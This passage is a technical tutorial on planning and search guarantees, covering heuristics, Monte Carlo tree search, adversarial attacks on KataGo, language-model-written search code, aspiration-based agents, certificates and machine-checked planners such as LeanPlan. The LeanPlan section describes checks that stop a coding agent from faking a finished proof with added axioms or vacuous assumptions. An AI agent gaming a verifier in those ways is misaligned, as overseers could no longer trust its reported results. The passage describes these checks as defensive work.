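A designer can rarely check a heuristic against the true costs, because finding those would require solving the problem. Designers usually relax the problem instead, dropping some of its restrictions so that every real plan remains valid and costs no more than before. The lowest-cost plan for the relaxed problem then can't cost more than the lowest-cost real plan, so its cost is an admissible estimate. Straight-line distance is admissible for road maps because it is the cost for a traveller who may leave the road. The robot's heuristic comes from dropping the ban on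 X, which is also why it directs the search towards A.

For problems with several goals, Ghallab and colleagues describe two simple estimates, both based on the cost of achieving each goal separately. The first is the largest of these costs. It is admissible but gives little information about problems with many goals. The second is the sum of the costs. It usually guides the search better, but it isn't admissible because it counts an action twice if that action achieves two goals.

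A further relaxation ignores everything that actions delete, so a robot that moves from S to B is then in both places at once. An optimal plan for the relaxed problem gives an admissible estimate, but finding one is NP-hard, so planners often use a faster approximation called the FF heuristic, which can overestimate. A designer who wants optimal plans therefore has to accept a slower or less informative heuristic, and has to trust the argument that it is admissible unless a proof checker has verified it.

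### "No plan exists" and "no plan found"

If a complete search runs to the end and finds nothing, the model contains no permitted plan. That conclusion does not follow if the search stops because it has run out of time or memory. Suppose the robot starts at A and the budget allows one expansion. The search expands A, discards X, puts P on the frontier and stops. No plan exists, but the search would have to expand P to establish that.

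If no plan exists, someone has to change the goal, the constraints or the building, but if the search ran out of budget, a bigger budget or a better heuristic might be enough. When a planner reports both results as "failure", its user cannot tell which of these changes is needed.

Inconclusive results are common in practice. Steinmetz and colleagues tested plain filtering on 290 tasks that had no compliant plan, and it ended without an answer on 207 of them.

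Faster computers narrow this gap but won't close it. A problem with 100 yes/no variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. Checking all of them at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. A good algorithm avoids most of the states in most problems. But Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete when every action is listed explicitly, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

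Even writing out the plan can take too long. If the state variables are the 100 digits of a binary counter and each action adds one, the plan from all zeros to all ones has 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 steps.

Ghallab and colleagues give a still higher worst-case complexity, EXPSPACE, for problems that use action templates with parameters. A template such as "move from ?from to ?to" can stand for a huge number of actions, so the description can be exponentially shorter than a list of every action. They add that particular domains are usually much easier than the worst case.

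A planner can sometimes prove that no plan exists by using a relaxed problem in which actions never delete facts. The set of facts the agent can reach then only grows, so the planner can compute all of it quickly. If the set doesn't contain the goal, the real problem has no plan either. For example, if the designer has removed the passage from A to X, this test shows immediately that a robot at A can't reach G. If the relaxed problem has a plan, the real problem may still have none, so the search has to continue.

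A robot that has to move before its search is finished needs a different sort of guarantee, which real-time search tries to provide.

### Sampling instead of searching everything

In the game of Go, a program can't follow every line of play to the end of the game. Monte Carlo tree search therefore samples. Each simulation follows a path down a tree of moves, estimates the result from the position it reaches and updates the average result of every move along the path. The best-known version, UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in 2006, chooses the move with the largest value of

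average result + c √(ln N / n)

Here N is the number of simulations that have reached the current position, n is the number of those that then took this move, and c is a constant. The second term grows while the search tries other moves, so UCT never permanently stops trying any move.

UCT's convergence theorem guarantees that the probability of choosing a suboptimal first move tends to zero as the number of simulations grows. But after any finite number of simulations, the recommended move can still be suboptimal, and the theorem gives the user no way to determine whether it is.

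Coquelin and Munos showed in 2007 how slow the convergence can be. In their trees, the best result lies at the end of a long path, and at every step some other move looks better. UCT tries a move that looks inferior only about ln N times in N simulations, so trying it n times takes about eⁿ simulations. When the path requires such a move at every level, the number of simulations needed at one level becomes the exponent at the level above. Ignoring constants, three levels take e to the power eᵉ, or about 3.8 million simulations, and four levels take a number with over 1.6 million digits.

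The original proof also had a gap. The results that UCT averages for a move keep shifting as the search below that move improves, and the proof relied on the assumption that they settle down faster than anyone had shown. Shah, Xie and Xu later proved convergence for a modified version in which the bonus for neglected moves grows as a power of N rather than as the logarithm of N. This makes the long-run guarantee more secure, but a user who stops after a fixed number of simulations still can't be sure of the best move in an arbitrary tree.

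Go programs that combine Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network that evaluates positions can beat every human player, but they have still failed at finite search budgets, where guarantees that hold only in the limit do not apply. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to beat KataGo, one of the strongest of these programs. The attackers played poor Go by human standards, but they won most of their games by steering KataGo into positions that its network misjudged, typically ones in which a large group of stones forms a ring. Giving KataGo more simulations made the attack less successful but did not stop it. Tseng and colleagues later tested defended programs, some retrained on such attacks and one with a different kind of network, and new attackers beat those too.

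KataGo's model of the game was exact, since the rules of Go are fully known. It also filtered out illegal moves correctly, so it played legally even in the games it lost. But it had no guarantee of winning. A search that stops before the end of the game depends on its evaluation of the positions where it stops, and nobody has proved anything about how wrong a learned evaluation can be. Such errors don't affect constraint checks as long as the search tests the constraint itself instead of relying on the network's estimate of whether a state is dangerous.

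### Search code written by language models

Language models can also supply parts of a search, and the effect on its guarantees depends on which part.

*Tree of Thoughts* calls the model during the search to propose and judge the next steps, so every new puzzle needs a new set of calls. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024), in *Thought of Search*, object that methods of this kind are inefficient and give up both soundness and completeness. They instead have the model write two short programs: a successor function, which lists the moves available in a state and where each leads, and a goal test. An ordinary search algorithm then uses this code for every puzzle of the same type without calling the model again. After a human expert gave feedback on the code, it solved every instance in four sets of problems.

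In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues require the code to be sound and complete. A successor function is sound if every transition it lists is real, and complete if it lists every real transition. The same terms apply to the goal test. If the robot's successor function leaves out the move from B to C, the search returns the lift route, which is correct but not optimal. If it leaves out the move from S to B, the search wrongly reports that there is no plan. If it invents a passage from A to G, the search returns a plan that nobody can carry out.

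Their system, AutoToS, replaces the expert with automatic tests. It runs the model's code on states with known answers and sends any failure back to the model with an example. In the 24 Game, where a player has to make 24 from four numbers, one test checks that the goal test rejects the state [24, 1], which has a number left over. Another, called a partial soundness test, checks that each step leaves one fewer number. Tests of this kind catch many bad transitions without a full list of the good ones.

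The table gives the average number of model calls for both methods and, for AutoToS, the average accuracy (the share of instances solved) over five trials. The AutoToS figures are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the accuracies were measured with the partial soundness test included.

| Problem | Calls, with expert feedback (GPT-4) | Calls, AutoToS | Solved with the first code | Solved after all tests |
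|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Game | 2.2 | 3.4 | 70% | 100% |
| BlocksWorld (stacking blocks) | 3.8 | 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Mini crosswords | 3.8 | 5.8 | 40% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA (logical deduction) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | not tested | 2.2 | 76% | 93% |

The minimum is two calls, one for each program, so most of these problems needed very little correction. Cao and colleagues kept the test problems small enough for an uninformed search because they wanted to measure whether the code was correct, not how well the search handled large problems.

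Passing the tests proves neither soundness nor completeness, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. In one Sokoban trial without the partial soundness test, the code treated any square without a wall as free, even if it held a box, so the player could push boxes into one another. This code passed every test it was given but solved none of the instances correctly. In BlocksWorld, code from several models did not check that the robot arm was empty before it picked up a block, so any block it already held vanished from the state.

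Cao and colleagues therefore check every solution with a separate validator, which in BlocksWorld and Sokoban uses an independent formal description. This restores soundness, relative to that description, for the plans the system returns. It can't restore completeness, because when the search returns no plan there is nothing to validate.

Letting the model write only the heuristic is much less risky. The transitions then come from a trusted description, and errors in the model's code affect only how soon the search finds a plan and how good that plan is. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had language models write Python heuristics for the domains of a 2023 planning competition. In a simple Python planner, these heuristics solved more tasks than the FF heuristic. They also beat the C++ version of FF in Fast Downward, a much faster planner.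 *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies the idea to problems that are hard to write in PDDL. In both papers, the model writes its code beforehand and the planner does not call the model during the search.

*Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) proves that greedy best-first search with a model-written heuristic is sound, and also complete if the state space is finite. The proof requires the planner to disallow infinite heuristic values, for the reason seen above with h(B). The paper also proves that running a model-written policy directly is sound, with a random applicable action replacing any invalid choice, but it doesn't claim completeness. Moving from S to A is valid, so that choice wouldn't be replaced, and a policy that makes it will never deliver the parcel.

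More recently, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, have GPT-5.6-Sol write one program that should solve every problem in a domain. The model then writes a proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, that the program's plan is always executable and always reaches the goal. In one domain, a man walks along a one-way path, collecting spanners that each work only once, and tightens nuts at the far end. The program must have him pick up every spanner he passes, because he can't go back for one he missed.

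Valid proofs were obtained for 12 of 13 domains. Earlier automatic methods had worked only in simple cases, such as transport problems with a single vehicle. An earlier system had generated Python programs that solved every test problem in 14 domains, but researchers had to check by hand whether those programs solved every possible problem.

The new proofs hold for instances that satisfy a set of written constraints, for example that all usable spanners lie between the man and the nuts. If these constraints allow an unsolvable instance, no proof can exist. The theorem also doesn't cover costs or states to avoid. To keep the robot out of a particular state, a designer would have to build the ban into the actions' preconditions or add it to what the model must prove.

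### Aiming for a target instead of an optimum

An optimal plan is optimal only for the problem as written. If the designer forgets the ban on X, A\* returns S-A-X-G. Breadth-first search still returns the lift route, but only by luck, because that route happens to have the fewest moves. The example still shows a weakness of optimization, since an optimal search will break an unwritten rule if doing so saves anything.

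Jobst Heitzig and co-authors argue from failures of this kind that a powerful agent shouldn't maximize any measure of how the world turns out. Their agent is given a target, called an aspiration, and plans so that the expected total of some quantity over the run equals that target.

Suppose the robot's target is an expected total cost of 5. It first works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each state. At each step, it picks an action that meets the target exactly, or chooses randomly between one that would fall short and one that would exceed it, with probabilities that make the expected total equal the target. It then adjusts the target for the next state. At B, the robot has accumulated a cost of 1, so the remaining cost must average 4. Going through C would add 3 and taking the lift would add 5, so it chooses each with probability 1/2.

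The theorem guarantees that the expected total equals the target if the target lies between the lowest and highest values at the start. It requires a finite model that has no cycles and predicts the transitions correctly. The robot's map meets these requirements once the designer removes A and P. The proof works backwards from the states where a run ends and shows that each step preserves the average.

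The guarantee applies only to the average, and in this example every run has a total cost of either 4 or 6. Heitzig and co-authors point out that the agent can reduce the spread by choosing actions whose expected totals are close to the target. They advise against minimizing the spread completely, because that would be another form of optimization and would leave less room to choose actions for their safety.

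A more serious problem is that an agent can hit a target by terrible means. In an example from Heitzig and co-authors, an agent whose target is a pre-industrial global temperature could in principle meet it on average by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The robot has the same problem on a smaller scale. With X back in the model, it can also average a cost of 5 by taking S-A-X-G one time in three and the lift otherwise.

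They reply that many policies usually meet a given target, whereas few maximize a given quantity, so the designer can select a moderate policy from a large set. But "moderate" is hard to define. They tried some simple rules on an agent that has to collect 14 apples in a week and can pick at most six a day. One rule made the agent pick as many as possible on the first two days, and another made it do nothing for four days and then pick at the maximum rate at the end. They attribute these results to the rules looking only one step ahead, and propose measures that take later actions into account, such as how much disorder the agent could cause.

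They also allow the target to be a range, because hitting an exact number might require unusually precise behaviour. The theorem still holds if the whole range is achievable. If a designer combines several safety measures into one score, that score can be wrong in the same way as any other objective. They therefore recommend that the agent choose randomly, with a preference for low-risk actions, instead of always taking the action with the best score. This limits how much the agent exploits an error in the score, but the agent sometimes takes an action that the score correctly marks as worse.

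For a danger the designer can name, a filter gives a stronger guarantee than aspirations do, because it removes the route through X from every mixture, whatever the target. The case for aspirations rests on dangers nobody has listed, but the theorem by itself offers no protection against those, because it covers only the quantity that has a target. Heitzig and co-authors also leave open what happens if their agent meets its target by getting another agent to maximize.

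## Certificates and machine-checked planners

The proof that A\* finds an optimal plan applies to the algorithm, but the robot runs a program that may not implement the algorithm correctly. If the programmer puts the goal test in the wrong place, as in the previous section, the program returns the lift route even though the theorem is true.

Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger (2026), in *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans*, write that almost no planner is free of implementation errors, and warn against concluding that a planner is sound because many of its plans were valid. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2021), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, found errors that checking plans can't reveal. In at least 24 cases, Madagascar, a well-established planner, wrongly reported that no plan existed within a given number of steps.

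Theorems on paper can also be less general than people think. Behnke and colleagues mention a 2025 result that A\* can miss an existing plan on an infinite graph, even with a perfect heuristic. The theorem in the previous section avoids this problem by assuming finitely many states.

A planner can supply evidence with each answer for a separate program to check, or someone can prove once that the planner's code is correct. Checking answers works for any planner, including one whose code nobody understands, but it doesn't help if the planner crashes or gives up. Abdulaziz and Kurz point out that a proof about the code can also guarantee completeness, but that verified programs are usually slower because proving every optimization correct is too much work.

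### Checking a plan

A plan is its own certificate. To check S-B-C-D-G, a program starts in state S, confirms that the move to B is applicable, computes the resulting state, and repeats this for the other three moves. It then tests whether the robot is at G and adds up the costs. Howey and Long's validator VAL does this for PDDL plans, regardless of how the planner found them.

The validator needs a model that includes the safety constraint. Suppose the designer has left the line (path A X) in the PDDL file and relies on a filter inside the search to enforce the ban. If the filter fails and the search returns S-A-X-G, a validator that reads only this file will accept the plan. If the designer had instead deleted the line, the validator would reject the plan at its second move, from A to X.

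Validators can have bugs too. In 2018 Abdulaziz and Lammich published a validator that they had proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover. A small program in the prover, called the kernel, checks every step of a proof, no matter how people or other programs constructed it. A bug elsewhere in the prover therefore can't make the kernel accept a false theorem.

The kernel can't check whether the definition of "valid plan" matches what people mean by it. Abdulaziz and Lammich therefore also proved some simple facts about their definitions, for example that a well-formed action always turns a valid state into another valid state.

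### Proving that no cheaper plan exists

A validator can confirm that S-B-C-D-G costs 4, but not that every other permitted plan costs at least as much, because that is a claim about all plans at once.

An invariant can prove it. The invariants in the first section were sets of states, but this one also has to keep track of cost, so it is a set of pairs, each with a state and the cost of reaching it. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, define a lower-bound certificate as an invariant with proofs of three lemmas:

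- Initial state lemma: the invariant holds for the initial state at cost 0.
- Inductivity lemma: if the invariant holds for a state and a cost, it still holds after any applicable action, with the cost of the action added.
- Goal lemma: the invariant does not hold for any goal state at a cost below the bound.

The proof that no permitted plan for the robot costs less than 4 uses the invariant in the middle column below. This invariant doesn't hold for X at any cost value.

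| State | Invariant holds if the cost is at least | Least cost after each move |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | A: 1; B: 1 |
| A | 1 | P: 2 |
| B | 1 | C: 2; G by the lift: 6 |
| C | 2 | D: 3 |
| D | 3 | G: 4 |
| P | 2 | P: 3 |
| G | 4 | none |

The initial state lemma holds because the robot starts at S with a cost of 0. The inductivity lemma holds because each cost in the last column is at least as high as the middle column's entry for the state the robot moves to. For example, the lift brings the robot to G at a cost of at least 6, and the invariant requires only 4. The goal lemma holds because the invariant excludes G at any cost below 4.

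Suppose a permitted plan with a cost of 3 existed. The invariant would hold at the plan's start and after each move, so it would hold for G at a cost of 3, which contradicts the goal lemma. Dold and colleagues use the same argument, which works for any problem and any bound, to prove that their certificates are sound.

A false claim has no certificate. For example, a certificate that every plan costs at least 5 would need an entry of 5 for G. The inductivity lemma would then fail for the move from D unless the entry for D rose to 4. The entries for C, B and S would in turn have to rise to 3, 2 and 1, so the initial state lemma would fail.

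The verifier builds its own description of the actions from the original problem, so a planner can't pass the check by solving a different problem. If the original problem didn't ban X, the robot could move from A to X at a cost of 2. The invariant doesn't hold there, so the verifier would reject the certificate. Adding X to the invariant wouldn't help, because the next move reaches G at a cost of 3.

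Proving that no plan exists requires a simpler invariant, with no costs in it. For a robot that starts at A, the trap {A, P} from the section on safety constraints is enough. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert introduced certificates of this kind for planners in 2017. *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4* (Nicodemus, 2026) formalizes them in the theorem prover Lean.

### Producing certificates during the search

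In a large problem, the planner has to generate the invariant itself. Dold and colleagues show how A\* can do this as it runs, by recording each state it expands along with the cost of reaching it. For each state still on the frontier at the end, the heuristic has to supply a proof that continuing from there can't reach the goal at a total cost below the bound.

For the robot with the heuristic from the previous section, A\* expands P before it reaches G. If the heuristic value of P were 3 instead of 2, P would have an f of 5 and would still be on the frontier when the search ended. We would then have to use the heuristic to justify leaving P unexpanded, which is easy here because P leads only to itself.

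The bound isn't available until the search has found a plan, so the search writes placeholders into the proof and fills them in at the end.

The certificates consist of pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over variables that are either 0 or 1. A few such variables can represent a cost in binary, so arithmetic on costs is easy to express. For the robot's last move, the proof has the inequality cost ≥ 3 before the move and the equation new cost − cost = 1. Adding the two gives new cost ≥ 4. VeriPB, an existing proof checker, can verify such steps without any planning-specific rules.

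Dold and colleagues work out the details for two kinds of heuristic. The h-max heuristic ignores everything that actions delete and estimates the cost of reaching a set of facts as the highest cost of reaching any one of them. A pattern database drops some of the state variables, solves the smaller problem in advance and stores the results. Dold and colleagues expect the method to work for many other heuristics but haven't yet shown this.

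They calculate that writing the certificate slows A\* down by at most a constant factor. This result is theoretical, and the constant could be large. *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization* (Koops, 2025) gives figures from related fields. Writing a proof adds about 10 per cent or less to the running time of SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. It sometimes makes the more expressive solvers that use VeriPB at least ten times slower.

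The verifier runs in polynomial time in the combined size of the problem and the certificate, but the certificate can be enormous. Abdulaziz and Kurz note that short certificates can't exist for all planning problems unless NP equals PSPACE, which most computer scientists doubt. Plans can also be enormous. For the 100-digit counter in the previous section, a validator would have to check 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 steps.

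Accepting a certificate also means trusting that the format is sound and the checker works correctly. *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* (Traytel, 2026) gives a machine-checked version of the soundness proof. Language models wrote much of it, but this doesn't make it less reliable because a kernel checked the steps. VeriPB has a formally verified backend, CakePB, which Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues (2026) describe in *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB*.

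### Verifying the planner

Abdulaziz and Kurz verified the central part of a planner that works by translating planning into logic. The planner asks whether a plan with at most h steps exists, and expresses the question as a formula. For the robot, the formula's variables stand for statements such as "the robot is at B after one step" and "the second action is the move from B to C". The formula requires that:

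- the robot starts at S and is at G after the last step
- the preconditions of each chosen action are true before it, and its effects are true after it
- a fact changes only if one of the chosen actions changes it

A SAT solver then looks for values that make the formula true. None exist when h = 1, but when h = 2 the solver finds values that encode the lift route, and the planner translates them back into a plan.

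If the translation is wrong, the formula may have no solution even though the problem has a plan. Abdulaziz and Kurz found errors of this kind in Madagascar by comparing its formulas with those from their own translation. They proved in Isabelle/HOL that their translation can't fail in this way, and that any plan it translates back is valid.

The verified program often ran out of memory because it builds the entire formula before writing any of it out. In the logistics domain, the solver Kissat found solutions for 358 of the verified program's formulas and 986 of Madagascar's. When the verified program finished, Kissat usually solved its formulas faster than Madagascar's.

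Each of these theorems covers a single limit h. Proving that no plan of any length exists also requires an upper bound on the length of a shortest plan, which is seven moves on the robot's map. Abdulaziz and Kurz say their program could be combined with existing verified programs that compute such bounds and solve the formulas.

Behnke and colleagues verified A\* itself in Lean, and they believe theirs is the first complete machine-checked proof for it. They also verified breadth-first search, depth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm. The four algorithms share most of their code, so they had to do most of the proof only once. The proof relies on six invariants of the search. One is that every state reached, except the first, has a recorded predecessor with an edge leading to it. Following these records back from G through D, C and B to S gives the robot's plan, and the invariants guarantee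 that every move in it exists.

They also formalized several heuristics, including h-max, and proved that A\* returns an optimal plan whenever the heuristic is admissible. Their planner doesn't yet have a verified way to read PDDL files. Abdulaziz and Kurz had added one to their own planner by 2023, but it is written for Isabelle and can't simply be reused in Lean.

### LeanPlan

A heuristic designed for a particular domain can guide the search much better than a general-purpose one such as h-max. Language models can write domain-specific heuristics, but without a proof nobody knows whether they are admissible. In *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), a language model also writes the proof.

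Admissibility is hard to prove directly because it depends on the cost of every plan from every state. LeanPlan instead requires two properties that can be checked locally:

- The heuristic is goal-aware: h(s) = 0 for every goal state s.
- The heuristic is consistent: h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′) whenever action a, with cost c(a), leads from s to s′.

Consistency means that no action lowers the estimate by more than the action's cost. Over a whole plan, the estimate therefore falls by at most the plan's total cost. Since the estimate is 0 at the goal, it can't have started higher than that total. This is true of every plan, including the lowest-cost plan, so the heuristic never overestimates.

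The robot's heuristic from the previous section passes both tests. Changing h(C) to 10 makes the move from C to D fail the consistency test, because 10 is more than 1 + 1. Finding this error takes one comparison and doesn't require knowing the true cost from C. However, the test is slightly too strict. If h(S) is 4 and h(B) is 1, the move from S to B fails even though neither value is an overestimate.

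Miconic, a domain about a lift, is a good example of what the model wrote. The lift can go from any floor to any other in one action, and each passenger has to board at one floor and leave at another. Every action costs 1. The heuristic is

h = 2|W| + |R| + |F|

W is the set of passengers still waiting, and R is the set of passengers riding in the lift. F is the set of floors where someone has to board or leave, excluding the lift's current floor. A waiting passenger counts twice because they still have to board and leave.

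Suppose the lift is at floor 1 with one passenger inside, who wants to go to floor 5. Two more are waiting at floor 2, one for floor 3 and one for floor 5. Then |W| = 2, |R| = 1 and F = {2, 3, 5}, so h = 4 + 1 + 3 = 8. The cheapest plan also has eight actions:

| Action | \|W\| | \|R\| | \|F\| | h afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 2 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| go to floor 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| first passenger boards | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
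| second passenger boards | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| go to floor 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| one passenger leaves | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| go to floor 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| one passenger leaves | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| last passenger leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The heuristic is consistent because no action can lower h by more than 1. Moving the lift removes at most one floor from F. Boarding reduces 2|W| by 2 but increases |R| by 1, and leaving reduces |R| by 1. Neither removes a floor from F, because both happen at the lift's current floor, which F doesn't include.

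The estimate h can still be too low. If one passenger wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3, another wants to go from 3 to 2, and the lift is at floor 1, then h = 6, but the shortest plan has seven actions because the lift has to visit one of the floors twice.

### Checking the model's proof

For each domain, a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol received a set of training problems and wrote a heuristic in Lean, along with a proof that the heuristic is goal-aware and consistent. The agent could test the heuristic on the training problems and revise it. On average, this took about 70 minutes and cost about $17 per domain.

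The agent could also write down assumptions its proof needed, such as that no block in Blocksworld has two blocks directly on top of it. LeanPlan tests these assumptions on each new problem and doesn't use the heuristic if any fails.

Pereira and colleagues use a separate program to check the agent's work rather than rely on its report that the proof is finished. The program rejects the agent's files if they contain a new axiom, since with a suitable axiom one can prove anything. It also rejects three Lean commands that skip a proof or rely on unverified code. It then rebuilds everything, so that Lean's kernel checks the proof again, and confirms that the theorems depend only on Lean's standard axioms.

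A valid proof could still be useless. A heuristic that is always 0 is admissible but doesn't guide the search. The checking program therefore accepts a heuristic only if LeanPlan, using it, solves at least as many training problems as Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, and expands fewer states in total on the problems both solve. An agent could also make its proof trivial by choosing assumptions that no problem satisfies, so the assumptions must hold for every training problem.

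This last check uncovered an error in a benchmark problem from the 2023 planning competition's training set, in which robots paint floor tiles and must not share a tile. The problem file listed a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it, so a second robot could move there. Pereira and colleagues reported the error, and it has since been corrected. An ordinary planner would have accepted the file and might have returned a plan that put two robots on one tile. A validator would have accepted that plan.

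### Results and limits

The agent produced an accepted heuristic and proof for each of the 13 domains. Ten domains came from the 2023 competition, and Pereira and colleagues designed the other three so that the model couldn't have seen them in its training data. The table gives the number of test problems each planner solved within 300 seconds. "Blind" means the planner had no useful heuristic.

| Planner | Competition domains (900 problems) | New domains (270 problems) |
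|---|---|---|
| Scorpion, blind | 157 | 9 |
| LeanPlan, blind | 154 | 8 |
| Scorpion, LM-cut heuristic | 198 | 11 |
| Scorpion, recommended settings | 221 | 51 |
| LeanPlan, generated heuristics | 281 | 67 |

With blind search, LeanPlan took about 1.5 times as long as Scorpion on the competition problems that both solved, which indicates how much verification slows the search. It still solved nearly as many problems, and the generated heuristics more than made up for the slowdown.

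Much of the lead comes from one domain, Spanner, where LeanPlan solved 72 problems and Scorpion 30. LeanPlan's heuristic there recognizes when the man has too few usable spanners left. Without Spanner, LeanPlan solved 209 problems in the competition domains and Scorpion 191, and Scorpion did better in four of the ten. Pereira and colleagues ran the agent only once per domain, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary.

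LeanPlan's theorems cover optimal plans but not dead ends or unsolvable problems. Heuristics in Lean return whole numbers, so LeanPlan marks dead ends with 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, instead of infinity. The proof guarantees that no plan from such a state costs less than 2⁴⁰, but a plan costing 2⁴⁰ or more could exist. When the search runs out of states, LeanPlan therefore reports that it found no plan, not that none exists. Proving that no plan exists for a robot that starts at A would still require a certificate such as the set {A, P}.

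LeanPlan also requires every action to cost 1, so it can't handle the lift on the robot's map, which costs 5. Its assumptions excluded three of the 1,170 test problems, one of which Scorpion solved.

### What remains unproved

Each method still relies on some things that nobody has proved.

| Method | What it proves | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Plan validator | this plan reaches the goal in the model | the validator, unless it is verified, and its parser |
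| Lower-bound certificate | no plan for this problem costs less than the bound | the proof checker and the translation of the problem into constraints |
| Verified SAT translation (2021 version) | the formulas are correct for every valid input | the parser, the program that prepares the input, and the SAT solver |
| LeanPlan | every plan it returns is optimal, if the problem passes the checks | Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime, the PDDL parser, and the definitions of what PDDL means |

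A parser error can lead to a plan that is impossible to carry out, even if every step after parsing is correct. This can happen, for example, if the parser drops the last line of a file and that line is a precondition.

All of these proofs are about the model. As Pereira and colleagues acknowledge, a plan that is optimal in an inaccurate model may be unsafe in the real system. The proofs also don't cover the executor, which can fail even when it has a good plan.

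This happened to NASA's Remote Agent, a control system that flew on the spacecraft Deep Space 1 in May 1999. It had a planner and a separate program, the executive, that carried out the plans by running many tasks at once. On the second day of the experiment, ground controllers noticed that the Remote Agent had not switched off the spacecraft's ion engine when it was supposed to. The executive had deadlocked, meaning some of its tasks were waiting for signals that would never come.

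NASA researchers had looked for this sort of error before the flight. In 1997 Klaus Havelund, Michael Lowry and John Penix modelled part of the executive and examined it with SPIN, a program that searches all the states a model can reach. They found five errors in how the tasks worked together, and the developers agreed that testing would not have found them. In one, a task checked whether an event had occurred and, if not, went to sleep until it did. If the event occurred between the check and the sleep, the task missed it and could sleep for ever.

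The in-flight deadlock came from the same kind of mistake in a neighbouring part of the executive, which the 1997 analysis had not covered. It depended on a coincidence of timing that had not occurred in extensive ground tests. After the flight, a second team quickly found the mistake using SPIN.

If the delivery robot's executor stops at B, the only consequence is that the parcel doesn't arrive. When the spacecraft's executive stopped, the engine was still running, so the ground controllers had to switch it off.

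## Acting before a complete plan has been found

Waiting for a complete plan isn't always sensible. Cserna gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which finishes sooner if it spends 2 seconds planning a 10-second route than if it spends 10 seconds planning a 5-second one. Some machines can't wait at all, such as a fixed-wing aircraft, which has to keep flying while its planner searches.

In real-time search, the planner must return the next action within a fixed time. While the agent carries out one action, the planner searches from the state that action will lead to. It often runs out of time before it reaches the goal, so the agent commits to moves without knowing whether they lead there. The planner can filter out forbidden states only among those it has generated, so the agent's moves may lead to a dead end, or to a state from which every continuation enters a forbidden state.

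### Learning from wrong turns

The classic method is Learning Real-Time A\*, or LRTA\*, which Korf introduced in 1990. In its simplest form, it looks one move ahead. For each possible move, it adds the move's cost to the heuristic value of the resulting state. It takes the move with the lowest sum and stores that sum as the new heuristic value of the state it is leaving.

To see how this helps, suppose that the delivery robot can drive back from P to A and from A to S, at a cost of 1 each, and that P no longer leads to itself. The heuristic values again start at 3 for S, 2 for A, 3 for B and 2 for P.

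| Robot at | Sums for the permitted moves | New h for this state | Moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | A: 1 + 2 = 3; B: 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 | A |
| A | P: 1 + 2 = 3; S: 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 | P |
| P | A: 1 + 3 = 4 | 4 | A |
| A | S: 1 + 3 = 4; P: 1 + 4 = 5 | 4 | S |
| S | B: 1 + 3 = 4; A: 1 + 4 = 5 | 4 | B |

From B the robot continues through C and D to G. The trip costs 8, twice the optimum, but the robot arrives.

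An agent using LRTA\* always reaches the goal if the model is finite, every action has a positive cost, the heuristic is admissible and the goal is reachable from every state. If the agent leaves a state without raising its estimated remaining cost, the next state's estimate must be lower by at least the cost of the move. The estimate can't fall at every move around a loop and return to its starting value, so each loop raises the estimate of at least one state. But no estimate ever exceeds the true remaining cost, so the agent can't loop forever.

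On the robot's real map, where all moves are one-way, the first two moves are the same. At P the only move leads back to P, so the robot never enters X and never delivers. The estimate rises to 3, then 4, then 5, and it can keep rising because no route leads from P to G, which makes the true remaining cost infinite.

The premise that the goal is reachable from every state can fail. *The FF Planning System* (2011) calls problems where it holds free of dead ends. A solvable problem has no dead ends if the agent can undo every action, but one-way doors, momentum and limited supplies can all create them.

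Looking further ahead helps, but not reliably. LSS-LRTA\*, a later version by Koenig and Sun, expands entries in A\* order for as long as time allows. It then updates the heuristic values of all expanded states and moves towards the frontier entry with the lowest f. If it has time for two expansions on the robot's map, it expands S and A, which leaves B and P on the frontier, each with an f of 4. Whether the robot delivers the parcel then depends on how the program breaks ties.

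Another method, Time-Bounded A\*, continues a single A\* search from the starting state while the agent moves. If the best frontier entry lies on another branch, the agent walks back and takes that branch. *Real-Time LaCAM for Real-Time MAPF* (2025) builds a planner for many agents on the same idea. Time-Bounded A\* is complete because A\* is, but the agent must be able to go back, and the robot can't return from A to S.

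These rules are still in use. In *Parallel Heuristic Search as Inference for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Models* (2025), a robot that pushes objects gets a few seconds for each search. If it finds no complete path in that time, it takes the first few actions towards the frontier edge with the best f, then observes and searches again. The rule includes no check that the goal will still be reachable after those actions.

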